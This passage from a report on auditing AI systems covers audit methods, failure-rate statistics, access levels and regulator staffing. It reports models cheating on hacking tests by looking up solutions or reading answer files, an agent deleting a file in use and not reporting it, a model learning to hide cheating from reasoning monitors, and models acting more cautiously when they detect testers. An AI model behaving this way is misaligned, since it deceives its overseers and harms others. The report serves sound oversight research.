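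A governance auditor may also find failures by the people who use a system. The DRCF gives the example of a supermarket that uses facial recognition to check whether customers are old enough to buy alcohol. Even a very accurate system will not help if cashiers are too busy to ask for identification.

A company can follow a sensible process and still release a dangerous model because its staff did not think of the danger or their test did not measure it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives an example of a test score that is easy to misread. The security firm Dreadnode gave 22 leading models 23 hacking tasks. On average the models passed 41.5% of them, but when the firm audited the transcripts, it found that they had solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. A governance auditor who found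 the 41.5% figure in a company's records would have an accurate record of a score inflated by cheating.

That error makes models look more capable than they are, so a company that relied on the score would probably be too cautious. Underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous. If a company's testers gave a model too little time or poor tools, they could truthfully record that it had failed a test for dangerous abilities. An auditor without experience of such tests might not realise that the model could have done much better.

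The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) recommends that regulators collect evidence on outcomes as well as on a company's policies and processes.

### Six methods for inspecting a platform

The institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, wrote its report mainly for Ofcom, which was about to gain new powers over social media companies. For example, Ofcom might want to know whether a video platform recommends extreme diets to 13-year-olds. The report describes six audit methods. Five are empirical, meaning the auditor studies what users see or what the platform sends back. The sixth, a code audit, is technical.

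An audit could begin with a user survey. In 2020 Ofcom asked people about misinformation on COVID-19, and they named social media as one of the largest sources. A regulator can use a survey to decide where to look, but respondents may forget what they saw or give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Their answers also cannot establish whether a platform's recommendations caused the problem.

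In a scraping audit, a program opens web pages and copies what is on them. Ofcom could collect the platform's search results for "diet" and count the harmful videos. Researchers used this method on TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two websites for hiring freelancers, to study whether workers' race and gender were related to their ratings and search rankings. One scraping study had no data on where workers were, which matters because customers may reasonably prefer someone nearby, and in a segregated city that preference can look like racial bias. Scraping programs also break when a website changes its layout, and they often collect what an anonymous visitor sees, which may differ from what the platform recommends to a particular child.

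An auditor can use an API to request data directly from the platform. *Gender Shades* tested commercial facial recognition systems this way and found that their accuracy varied widely with skin colour and gender. Ofcom might require the platform to build a private API that returned the recommendations for a sample of anonymous 13-year-olds. Ofcom would then have to check that the API gave the same results as the app.

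In a sock-puppet audit, the regulator could create simulated teenagers, have half of them watch a dieting video, and compare what the platform recommended to each group afterwards. This is closer to an experiment than scraping is, because the auditor controls how the groups differ. According to the DRCF, the Wall Street Journal used 100 bots in 2021 to study what TikTok's algorithms learned from the videos the bots watched. The method's weakness is that a program only imitates a child and may do so poorly.

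In a crowd-sourced audit, real users record what the platform shows them, sometimes through a browser extension. The Citizen Browser project collected Facebook feeds this way from a varied panel of users. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers this stronger evidence of people's experience than sock puppets can provide. As of 2021, however, researchers had demonstrated the method only on desktop computers, a serious drawback for studying teenagers who use phones.

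A code audit could show Ofcom what the platform's designers set it to optimise and which facts about a user affect its recommendations. Computer scientists who examined the code of a DNA forensic system found an undisclosed function that discarded some data and could make the system include people whose DNA did not match the sample. An outside tester could easily have missed this.

Large platforms are much harder to inspect. Individual engineers rarely understand the whole codebase, and Ofcom would be unlikely to find a line of code instructing the platform to recommend diets to children. Such behaviour usually emerges when several algorithms process a lot of data. The institute therefore suggests that regulators ask for pseudocode, which describes each step in plain English, and check it against the real code.

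Testers of frontier models mostly work through an API, since a program can send a model thousands of questions and store the answers.

### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Thousands of questions may still be too few. If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean result became implausible. Statisticians often set the limit at 5%:

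(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

When an auditor sees no failures in testing, the auditor can still calculate a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were above that bound, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
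|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. That might be acceptable if the failure is a wrong restaurant address, but it would be disastrous if the failure is usable advice on biological weapons. If the auditor sees one failure in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 474,000 tests.

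In a small test by CAISI, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the Chinese model GLM-5.2. By the same arithmetic, this result would rule out only success rates above about 9%, even if the attacks had been a random sample of everything an attacker might try.

Nobody can carefully read 300,000 answers, so the auditor needs software to grade them, and that software makes mistakes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search transcripts for cheating. It checked this monitor against cases people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's figures as lower bounds because it may miss some cheating. If a grader misses half of all failures, the auditor needs twice as many tests.

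A failure that is rare in any single attempt also becomes likely when someone keeps trying to cause it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to break through models' safeguards. In its November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 1,000 times against the hardest model would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so a skilled one might need far fewer attempts.

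### Why an auditor's tests may not represent real use

The upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the kind of use the auditor sampled. Suppose 1% of conversations with a chatbot last more than 100 messages, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of those long conversations but never in shorter ones. It fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations overall. An auditor who asks 300,000 single questions will see no failures and may report a rate below 1 in 100,000, although the true rate is ten times that.

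*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The number of tests in an audit can be misleading. If an auditor writes 500 questions and has a program reword each one 600 times, the total is 300,000, but the answers are far from independent.

The wording of instructions can affect an audit's results as much as the choice of questions. Dreadnode repeated its hacking tasks after telling the models not to cheat. Under its strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. An auditor who tried only one set of instructions could report a cheating rate that was correct but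 did not apply to a customer who used another set.

The auditor could get a more representative sample from real conversations, with personal details removed. Only the developer has these conversations, so even an audit of inputs and outputs may depend on the developer's records. An auditor can instead find failures better by concentrating on unusual and difficult cases, but the share of failures in such a sample is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter them.

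Both AI systems and the firms that run them may also behave differently when they know that someone is testing them.

### Comparing models from the outside

Common failures are much easier to measure. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its tracker, which compares models on 17 safety tests without relying on the developers' internal records. One test measures "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

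| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A regulator would struggle to make this comparison from companies' own reports, because each company chooses its own tests. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be sampling error, but differences among the best models are less certain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

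How models rank also depends on which danger is tested. In tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. A test with 25 scenarios, however well designed, cannot rule out a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs. Auditors also cannot tell from such a test why one model cheats so much more than another.

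Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. In its baseline test, Dreadnode found cheating in 37.1% of the tasks that models passed. An earlier study, Meerkat, found it in 3.4% of successful attempts, and CAISI found it in 0.3% of its logs on similar hacking exercises. CAISI's percentage is lower partly because it also counted failed attempts, and the studies covered different models. How auditors search for cheating probably matters too. CAISI had people confirm each case it reported, but warned that its software might have missed others. It therefore presented its figures as what the software had detected and made no absolute claim about any model.

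### The dispute over black-box and white-box access

Gray Swan could detect cheating from outside because many models cheated often. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors with only black-box access would miss other problems, partly because nobody can try every possible input. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and try the most promising ones. This usually finds successful attacks much faster than trial and error.

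A black-box tester also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot does not explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. The difference matters if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief could run the model without the filter.

An auditor with white-box access can also train the model further. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them often remains in the weights. A small amount of extra training can remove the refusals and expose that knowledge. CAISI did not try this with GLM-5.2. Asking a model to explain its answers is a poor substitute, because the explanations may not match how it produced them.

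Casper and colleagues suggested reducing the risk of leaks by having auditors work on the company's premises or through a secure connection that lets them analyse the weights without copying them. Each additional person with access would still add some risk.

An auditor with white-box access who changes a model's internal activity directly may force it to give a harmful answer that no typed question would produce. That result is useful evidence of what knowledge the model contains, but it doesn't show how often users could get the answer. White-box access also doesn't let an auditor prove that a model is safe.

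Later research suggests that auditors can learn a lot without access to a model's weights. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, though companies may not show users the full text. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one model read another's reasoning to look for cheating on programming tasks. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the second model's actions and outputs. It worked even when the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it was checking. The finding supports Casper and colleagues' view that inputs and outputs are not enough, but an auditor could use this method with grey-box access.

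Tools for reading a model's internal activity are less mature. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain. Translating internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic was already running monitors built on such tools in production, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Given this caution from the developer's own specialists, a regulator should not expect to approve a model based on its internal activity alone.

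### How a training mistake at Google hid cheating

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if training has not distorted it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The model could then reduce the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

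Gemini 4 Argon increasingly cheated without mentioning it as training progressed, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention that it was cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

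Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process could not see the reasoning. The model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run with the penalty was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

An auditor who checked only the finished solutions might have noticed somewhat more cheating, but would not have learned that the model's reasoning now revealed cheating less reliably. One who searched the reasoning for signs of cheating would have found fewer and might have concluded that the model had improved. Either auditor would have needed to know what training had penalised to interpret the result correctly.

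That knowledge comes from training code and logs, which an auditor can study without white-box access to the model. A governance audit might not have been enough, because the penalty was a mistake and the company's documents could easily have described the intended training rather than the actual training. It would also have been hard for anyone but Google to make the comparison with a second run.

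The case gives some support for having developers do most of the testing, since Google found and published the problem. But outsiders learned of it only because Google chose to tell them. A regulator with the right to inspect training records would depend less on that choice, if its staff knew what to look for.

The OpenAI researchers had already found that such penalties could backfire. When they used a monitor of the model's reasoning in training, a little of this pressure improved the model's behaviour, but with too much the model learned to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. An auditor who plans to rely on written reasoning should therefore first ask whether the developer has rewarded or penalised the model for what that reasoning contains.

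### How long a result stays valid

When researchers repeated *Gender Shades* a year later, every company in the original study had released a new version of its product with smaller differences in accuracy between groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute credits the study with prompting significant changes by developers. The original results, though correct for the old versions, no longer described the products on sale.

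Frontier models can change at least as quickly. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Models from the same family can also differ. Gray Swan's reports on two Gemini 4 models, dated six days apart in November 2026, give rates of 18.6% for Hydrogen and 8.0% for Neon. Gray Swan therefore measures each release separately.

An auditor testing for rare failures has to start again with each new version of a model. If a model passes 300,000 tests and the developer then retrains it, the old tests no longer put a firm limit on its failure rate, because retraining could have changed any of its answers. It may be reasonable to expect similar versions to behave similarly, but the auditor should check by repeating some of the tests. The repeated tests would reveal a large change in behaviour but could easily miss a small one.

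A system can also change while its model stays the same, for instance if the developer loosens a filter or rewrites the standing instructions. The models in Dreadnode's study cheated much less when the firm changed only the instructions, so removing similar instructions after an audit might undo a good result.

Tests also lose their value if they leak into training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, but that makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality.

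Findings about a company's procedures may stay valid longer than test results. If an auditor confirms that safety staff can stop a release, this could remain true for several models, at least until the company reorganises or those staff leave. A finding about training data applies to every model trained on that data, but the next model may use different data.

Giving every audit the same expiry date therefore makes little sense. An auditor could instead list the changes that would invalidate the result, such as new weights, new tools or a very different group of users. The company would have to report these changes, or the regulator would have to watch for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that some of its methods are closer to continuous monitoring than to a single audit, and that regulators will need explicit legal powers to use them.

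### Which audit answers which question

A regulator can often use documents and interviews to check whether a company kept its promises. To answer most other questions, the developer, a third-party auditor or the regulator has to test the system or look inside it.

| Question | Kind of audit | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its safety framework? | Governance | Internal documents, records of decisions and interviews; sometimes the safeguards themselves |
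| Do staff act on the system's warnings? | Governance | Records and observation of staff at work |
| What does a platform recommend to a particular group of users? | Empirical | Simulated users or volunteers; a special API if the regulator can require one |
| How often does a model cheat on common tasks? | Empirical | Black-box |
| Does a model fail less than once in 100,000 uses? | Empirical | Black-box, with about 300,000 independent tests and a representative sample of real use |
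| Does a model's reasoning contain signs of cheating that its answers do not? | Empirical, with some internal information | Grey-box, including the full written reasoning |
| Does a model have dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share? | Technical | White-box, with permission to train the model further |
| Did a mistake in training cause a fault? | Technical | Training code, data and logs; ideally a second training run for comparison |
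| Is an earlier result still valid? | Governance and empirical | A record of changes since the audit, and access to the current version |

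## What a regulator needs for each kind of audit

A regulator that tests a frontier model itself needs specialists, computers, a secure place to work and a legal right to access the model. Critics of regulator-led audits doubt that many governments can assemble all of these. Reviewing a developer's plan takes fewer resources, but the regulator still needs people who know what a good test looks like.

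Some of the most detailed estimates of this work come from a worksheet that Stein and colleagues sent to specialists in early 2024. Eleven people replied: three from AI companies, three from regulators, two academics and three from non-profits. They estimated how many people each task in auditing one model would occupy, and for how long. The table uses their estimates for the following one to three years, assuming the risks prove serious. It counts five working days in a week and 20 in a month.

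| Audit | People | Powers and access | Equipment | Person-days for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: procedures and risk management | Compliance specialists, with advice from someone who has tested models | Power to demand documents and interview staff | Secure storage for unredacted reports | 25–190 |
| Empirical: standard tests | Machine-learning engineers | Black-box access | An ordinary connection to the model | 15–40 |
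| Empirical: attacks by experts | Engineers and specialists in fields such as biology or computer security | Black-box or grey-box access, ideally before release | Private test questions; secure handling of results | 200–2,000 |
| Technical: training data | Data scientists and lawyers | The data and records of its origin | Often the developer's own systems | 55–190 |
| Technical: tests with full access to the model | Machine-learning researchers, possibly with security clearance | White-box access | A secure facility or protected connection; powerful processors | 200–2,000 |

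The figures for empirical tests and tests with full access don't include judging the results, which the respondents thought would take three to 20 people another month. They attributed the wide ranges to new threats and changing methods. AI agents can now do some of the work, though not always reliably.

### Reviewing a plan competently

Suppose a developer plans to give biologists 40 hours to try to get dangerous advice from a new model, and to add safeguards if they succeed. An official with no technical training can check that the plan sets a threshold and makes someone responsible. But an official needs to have run such a test to judge whether 40 hours is enough. That person would ask whether the biologists used a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, how often they tried each question and who graded the answers.

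The reviewer will usually have to ask the developer's staff these questions. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

Chiodo also wants an audit team to include an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. A regulator that followed this rule strictly would have to hire counterparts to much of the developer's technical staff. That is probably excessive for reviewing a plan, which aims to find weak points and ask about them. But a regulator with no specialist in training data would have to accept most of what the company wrote on the subject.

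A review can also come too late. Three people could finish 60 person-days of review in four weeks. If the plan and results arrive when the model goes on sale, as the EU's code normally allows, the public will have used the model for a month before the regulator finds a fault.

### Getting hold of the model

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more testing experience than most public bodies. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days. AISI had less than a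 week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so a 17-day interruption could easily make it miss a whole test.

British regulators of digital markets and personal data have firmer powers. DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023) lists laws that let the CMA, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office obtain information from companies about their algorithms. These powers are for enforcing competition, financial and data protection law, so they do not give regulators a general right to test a frontier model before release.

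Regulators need computing power most for technical audits, because black-box tests usually run on the developer's machines. To retrain a model, a tester needs processors that can hold all of its weights and a site secure enough to keep the weights from being stolen. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. A regulator that sent its staff on these terms could avoid building a secure facility for every model. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture".

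Testers may also have to hide who they are. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the information about the person asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but it has become harder to spot because newer models' reasoning no longer mentions that they have recognised someone. A government office that tests models from an account in its own name could also get more cautious answers.

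Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of having detected a check. According to Krywko, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. A regulator that wanted evidence about both ordinary use and new problems would need its own test accounts and a legal way to handle other people's conversations.

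### Where the estimate of "hundreds" comes from

Stein and colleagues reached their estimate of hundreds of public auditors by comparing AI with other industries. For each American agency they looked at, they divided the number of staff who carry out or supervise audits by the revenue of the industry it oversees. They then multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

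| Field | Auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff if AI had the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, nuclear plants | 36 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity, power grids | 11 | 13.58 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.24 | Under 30 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.19 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 2 | About 0 | Under 30 |

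If AI turns out to be as critical and as concentrated as nuclear power, aviation or medical devices, a regulator would need between 100 and 2,000 people, according to the method. Most of them would have to be specialists. In aviation and medical devices, 70% to 90% of the agencies' auditing staff have technical jobs, compared with at most 20% in credit ratings, where the agency supervises private firms.

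Stein and colleagues call this a first, simplistic estimate and warn that an industry's size may not match its need for audits. If AI companies doubled their revenue by raising prices, the estimated number of auditors would double even if nobody had released another model. Agencies rarely publish how many staff work on each task, so the researchers often divided a department's staff equally among its tasks.

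The nuclear figure is the highest in the table and the least reliable. The researchers divided the 36 staff by the market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, which they put at about $0.36 billion. That gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not the 66.67 they printed, and would raise the figure for AI to 2,500. Dividing by $30 billion, which is closer to the value of the electricity the plants sell, would reduce the figure for AI to 30.

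The figure for company accounts, by contrast, is misleadingly low. It covers two officials who deal with board appointments and the budget at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but leaves out that body's own inspectors. A government that relied on this row would badly underestimate the cost of supervising private auditors.

"Hundreds" is therefore a reasonable guess for a regulator that tests many models in depth, but the comparison with other industries cannot narrow the estimate much further.

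### What public testing offices have now

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, the American testing office, for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is much less than the debates about CAISI might suggest. An appropriation lets an agency spend money, whereas an authorisation only allows Congress to appropriate it later.

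In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the office needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. CAISI can spend authorised money only if Congress also appropriates it.

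Even $10 million has to cover more than testing American models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft law from Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would give CAISI's director at least 17 duties, including evaluating foreign models, helping to write voluntary standards, developing ways to detect AI-generated content and analysing reports from licensed auditors. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

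CAISI's annual budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, ABC News reported in November 2026, which would put AISI's at roughly $80 million. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The government did not specify how many years the money covers, so the sum can't be added to the annual budget.

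Better pay would help these offices recruit, but it isn't the only thing that attracts specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted leading specialists on salaries below those in the private sector. The chance to examine unreleased models is probably part of the appeal, so losing that access might also make hiring harder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching these specialists with other jobs, such as funding research or introducing AI into public services.

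The EU has stronger powers than Britain but a smaller testing team. Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began. For online platforms, the European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in 2023, with about 30 planned posts. The Commission later advertised 50 more jobs enforcing its platform rules, for lawyers, policy specialists and assistants as well as data scientists. Stein and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of these jobs were technical.

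A platform regulator can have as many specialists as these AI offices. Ofcom employed close to 50 experts in data science and machine learning in 2023, according to the DRCF. They had tried a method for checking software that estimates people's ages and built their own models to study how well content moderation works.

### Six developers, 24 releases

The following example is an illustration. Imagine a regulator that oversees six developers, each of which makes four major releases a year. It could review the developer's plan and results for every release, test every release itself, or review all the plans and test a sample. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

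- Reviewing the plan and results for one release takes 60 person-days, which is within the range that Stein and colleagues' respondents gave for a governance audit.
- Testing one release in depth takes 1,000 person-days. The respondents' lowest estimates for all the parts of a model evaluation add up to 935.
- Each member of staff can spend 200 days a year on audits.
- The sample consists of one release from each developer, chosen at random.

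The table also gives the result for tests that take 300 person-days (a dozen people studying a single danger for five weeks) and about 8,500 person-days (the sum of the respondents' highest estimates).

| Approach | 300 days per test | 1,000 days per test | 8,500 days per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 24 plans | 1,440 days (7 staff) | 1,440 days (7 staff) | 1,440 days (7 staff) |
| Test all 24 releases | 7,200 days (36 staff) | 24,000 days (120 staff) | 204,000 days (1,020 staff) |
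| Review all 24 plans and test six releases | 3,240 days (16 staff) | 7,440 days (37 staff) | 52,440 days (262 staff) |

The number of staff a regulator needs depends much more on how long a test takes than on how long it takes to review a plan. The mixed approach would need 33 staff if reviewing a plan took 25 days instead of the assumed 60, and 53 if it took 190. Changing the length of a test varies the number of staff from 16 to 262. People who disagree about whether a government can test frontier models may therefore have different tests in mind.

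Under the middle assumption, the mixed approach needs 37 people. The EU's evaluation unit is almost exactly that size, so it could manage the work only if everyone in it did nothing else. AISI has tested about 30 models since late 2023, or roughly 12 a year. The regulator in the example would have to test twice as many each year to cover every release.

Annual averages also don't show whether a regulator can meet deadlines. To finish a test that takes 1,000 person-days in one month, a regulator needs 50 people. An office with 120 staff could test two releases in a month, which is the average in the example, but a third release would have to wait. The office with 37 staff would need 27 working days for a single test, even if it stopped reviewing plans to do it. A regulator must either keep some staff in reserve or be able to delay a release.

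Testing only a sample of releases saves work but can miss unsafe ones. If a developer neglects safety in one of its four releases in a year, a regulator that tests one at random has a 25% chance of picking it. If the developer does this once a year for three years, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 58%, assuming a test always finds the fault. The regulator could improve its chances by choosing the release with the largest jump in ability, but developers might then guess which models would escape testing.

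### Finding more money and people

A regulator could fund its work by charging the industry. At $250,000 a person, the 120 staff who test every release would cost $30 million a year, or $5 million for each developer. Stein and colleagues recommend combining industry fees with public money. The FCA already funds itself through fees from the firms it regulates. Fees fixed by law threaten independence less than a contract with a private auditor does, because a company cannot withhold them or hire a friendlier regulator after a bad report.

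The EU charges very large online platforms for supervision but caps the fee at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. The same formula could exempt a frontier developer that spent more on computing than it earned. A fee for each major release would match the regulator's workload more closely, although a developer could avoid it by calling a release minor.

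A regulator can borrow experts more quickly than it can hire them. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance, for times when several models need auditing at once. Staff on loan from a developer would know the latest methods, but they would return to their employer afterwards. The regulator could keep them away from their own company's models, but they would still see its competitors' secrets.

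Regulators can also share specialists. By 2023 the four British regulators in the DRCF had each built up their own technical staff, although they exchanged methods. France has a central unit, PEReN, which has lent data scientists to regulators and ministries since 2020. PEReN also belongs to INESIA, the institute for evaluating AI that France created in 2025 by linking existing bodies. Sharing most helps a small regulator that needs a machine-learning specialist for two months a year. But several authorities may want the same people at once, and confidentiality laws may stop specialists from using what they learned for one authority in their work for another.

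Software for testing models is easier to share than staff. AISI publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. A new office that adopts Inspect doesn't have to write its own program, but it still needs people to devise the questions and interpret the answers.

The FCA can require a skilled-person report, in which an expert reviews a company at the company's expense. The FCA can appoint the expert itself or make the company appoint one the FCA has nominated or approved. The CMA and Ofcom now have similar powers over the firms they supervise.

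If the regulator in the example ordered such reports for its six sampled releases, the companies would pay for 6,000 days of testing. If the regulator spent 50 days supervising each report, it would need nine staff instead of 37. But the testing would still require the same number of specialists, and companies would compete for them with the regulator and with each other.

### Can a regulator judge tests that it never runs?

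A nine-person office would depend almost entirely on its ability to tell good work from bad. Some supporters of regulator-led audits argue that it would gradually lose this ability, because people learn to judge tests by running them. Stein and colleagues take a similar view and advise AI safety institutes to build their expertise by doing audits.

One argument for this is that companies and their auditors may keep what they learn to themselves. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the financial auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal. A regulator that only reads finished reports will learn little about methods that failed or problems the writer chose to leave out.

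Experience with one kind of audit may not prepare a regulator for another. The American meat inspectors who could not judge plants' safety plans had years of experience with inspections, but had not learned the skill that the new rules required. Similarly, a regulator that ran standard question-and-answer tests on every model might be poorly prepared to judge an expert attack or a study of a model's internal workings.

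There is also some evidence that regulators can do less testing and still stay informed. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in fields such as aviation and medical devices learned from continued access to companies' information. This helped them write more standardised guidelines and, over time, leave more of the auditing to private firms. The study did not measure officials' skills before and after the change, so it cannot show whether they lost any. But it suggests that a regulator should secure access to information before handing over the testing, and that the handover is safer once methods have settled.

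Methods for testing frontier AI are still changing, so experience goes out of date quickly. An official who last tested a model in 2023 may never have seen a model look online for the answers to its own test. This makes the warning about lost skills more plausible for AI than for a stable technology, although nobody appears to have measured the effect.

A regulator could guard against it with a small staff. Repeating standard tests on all 24 releases in the example would take between 360 and 960 person-days, or two to five staff. Officials would learn less from these tests than from a difficult investigation, so the regulator might also examine one release a year in depth, which would require about five more staff.

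## Whether auditors chosen and paid by the firm report truthfully

A regulator that leaves most of the testing to others has to rely on what they report. An auditor hired by the company has a reason to please it, because the company decides whether to rehire the auditor next year. But the auditor may also have a reason to report truthfully, for fear of losing its licence or reputation. Theory can't settle which motive is stronger, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

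### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial Indian state, ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

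Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. In 2009 and 2010, 240 randomly chosen plants kept the old system and the other 233 moved to a new one, which had four parts:

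- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
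- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported airborne particle levels in a narrow band just below the legal limit for 73% of these plants, and above the limit for only 7%. In the back-checks, 19% were in the band and 59% were above the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors had apparently skipped some measurements and written down a figure that would attract no attention.

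The table covers all the pollutants. Its percentages are approximate, because they come from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Researchers assign the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. But auditors still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the particle limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

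In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Readings from the same audit firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when the plant had not chosen the auditor, so better auditors do not explain the change.

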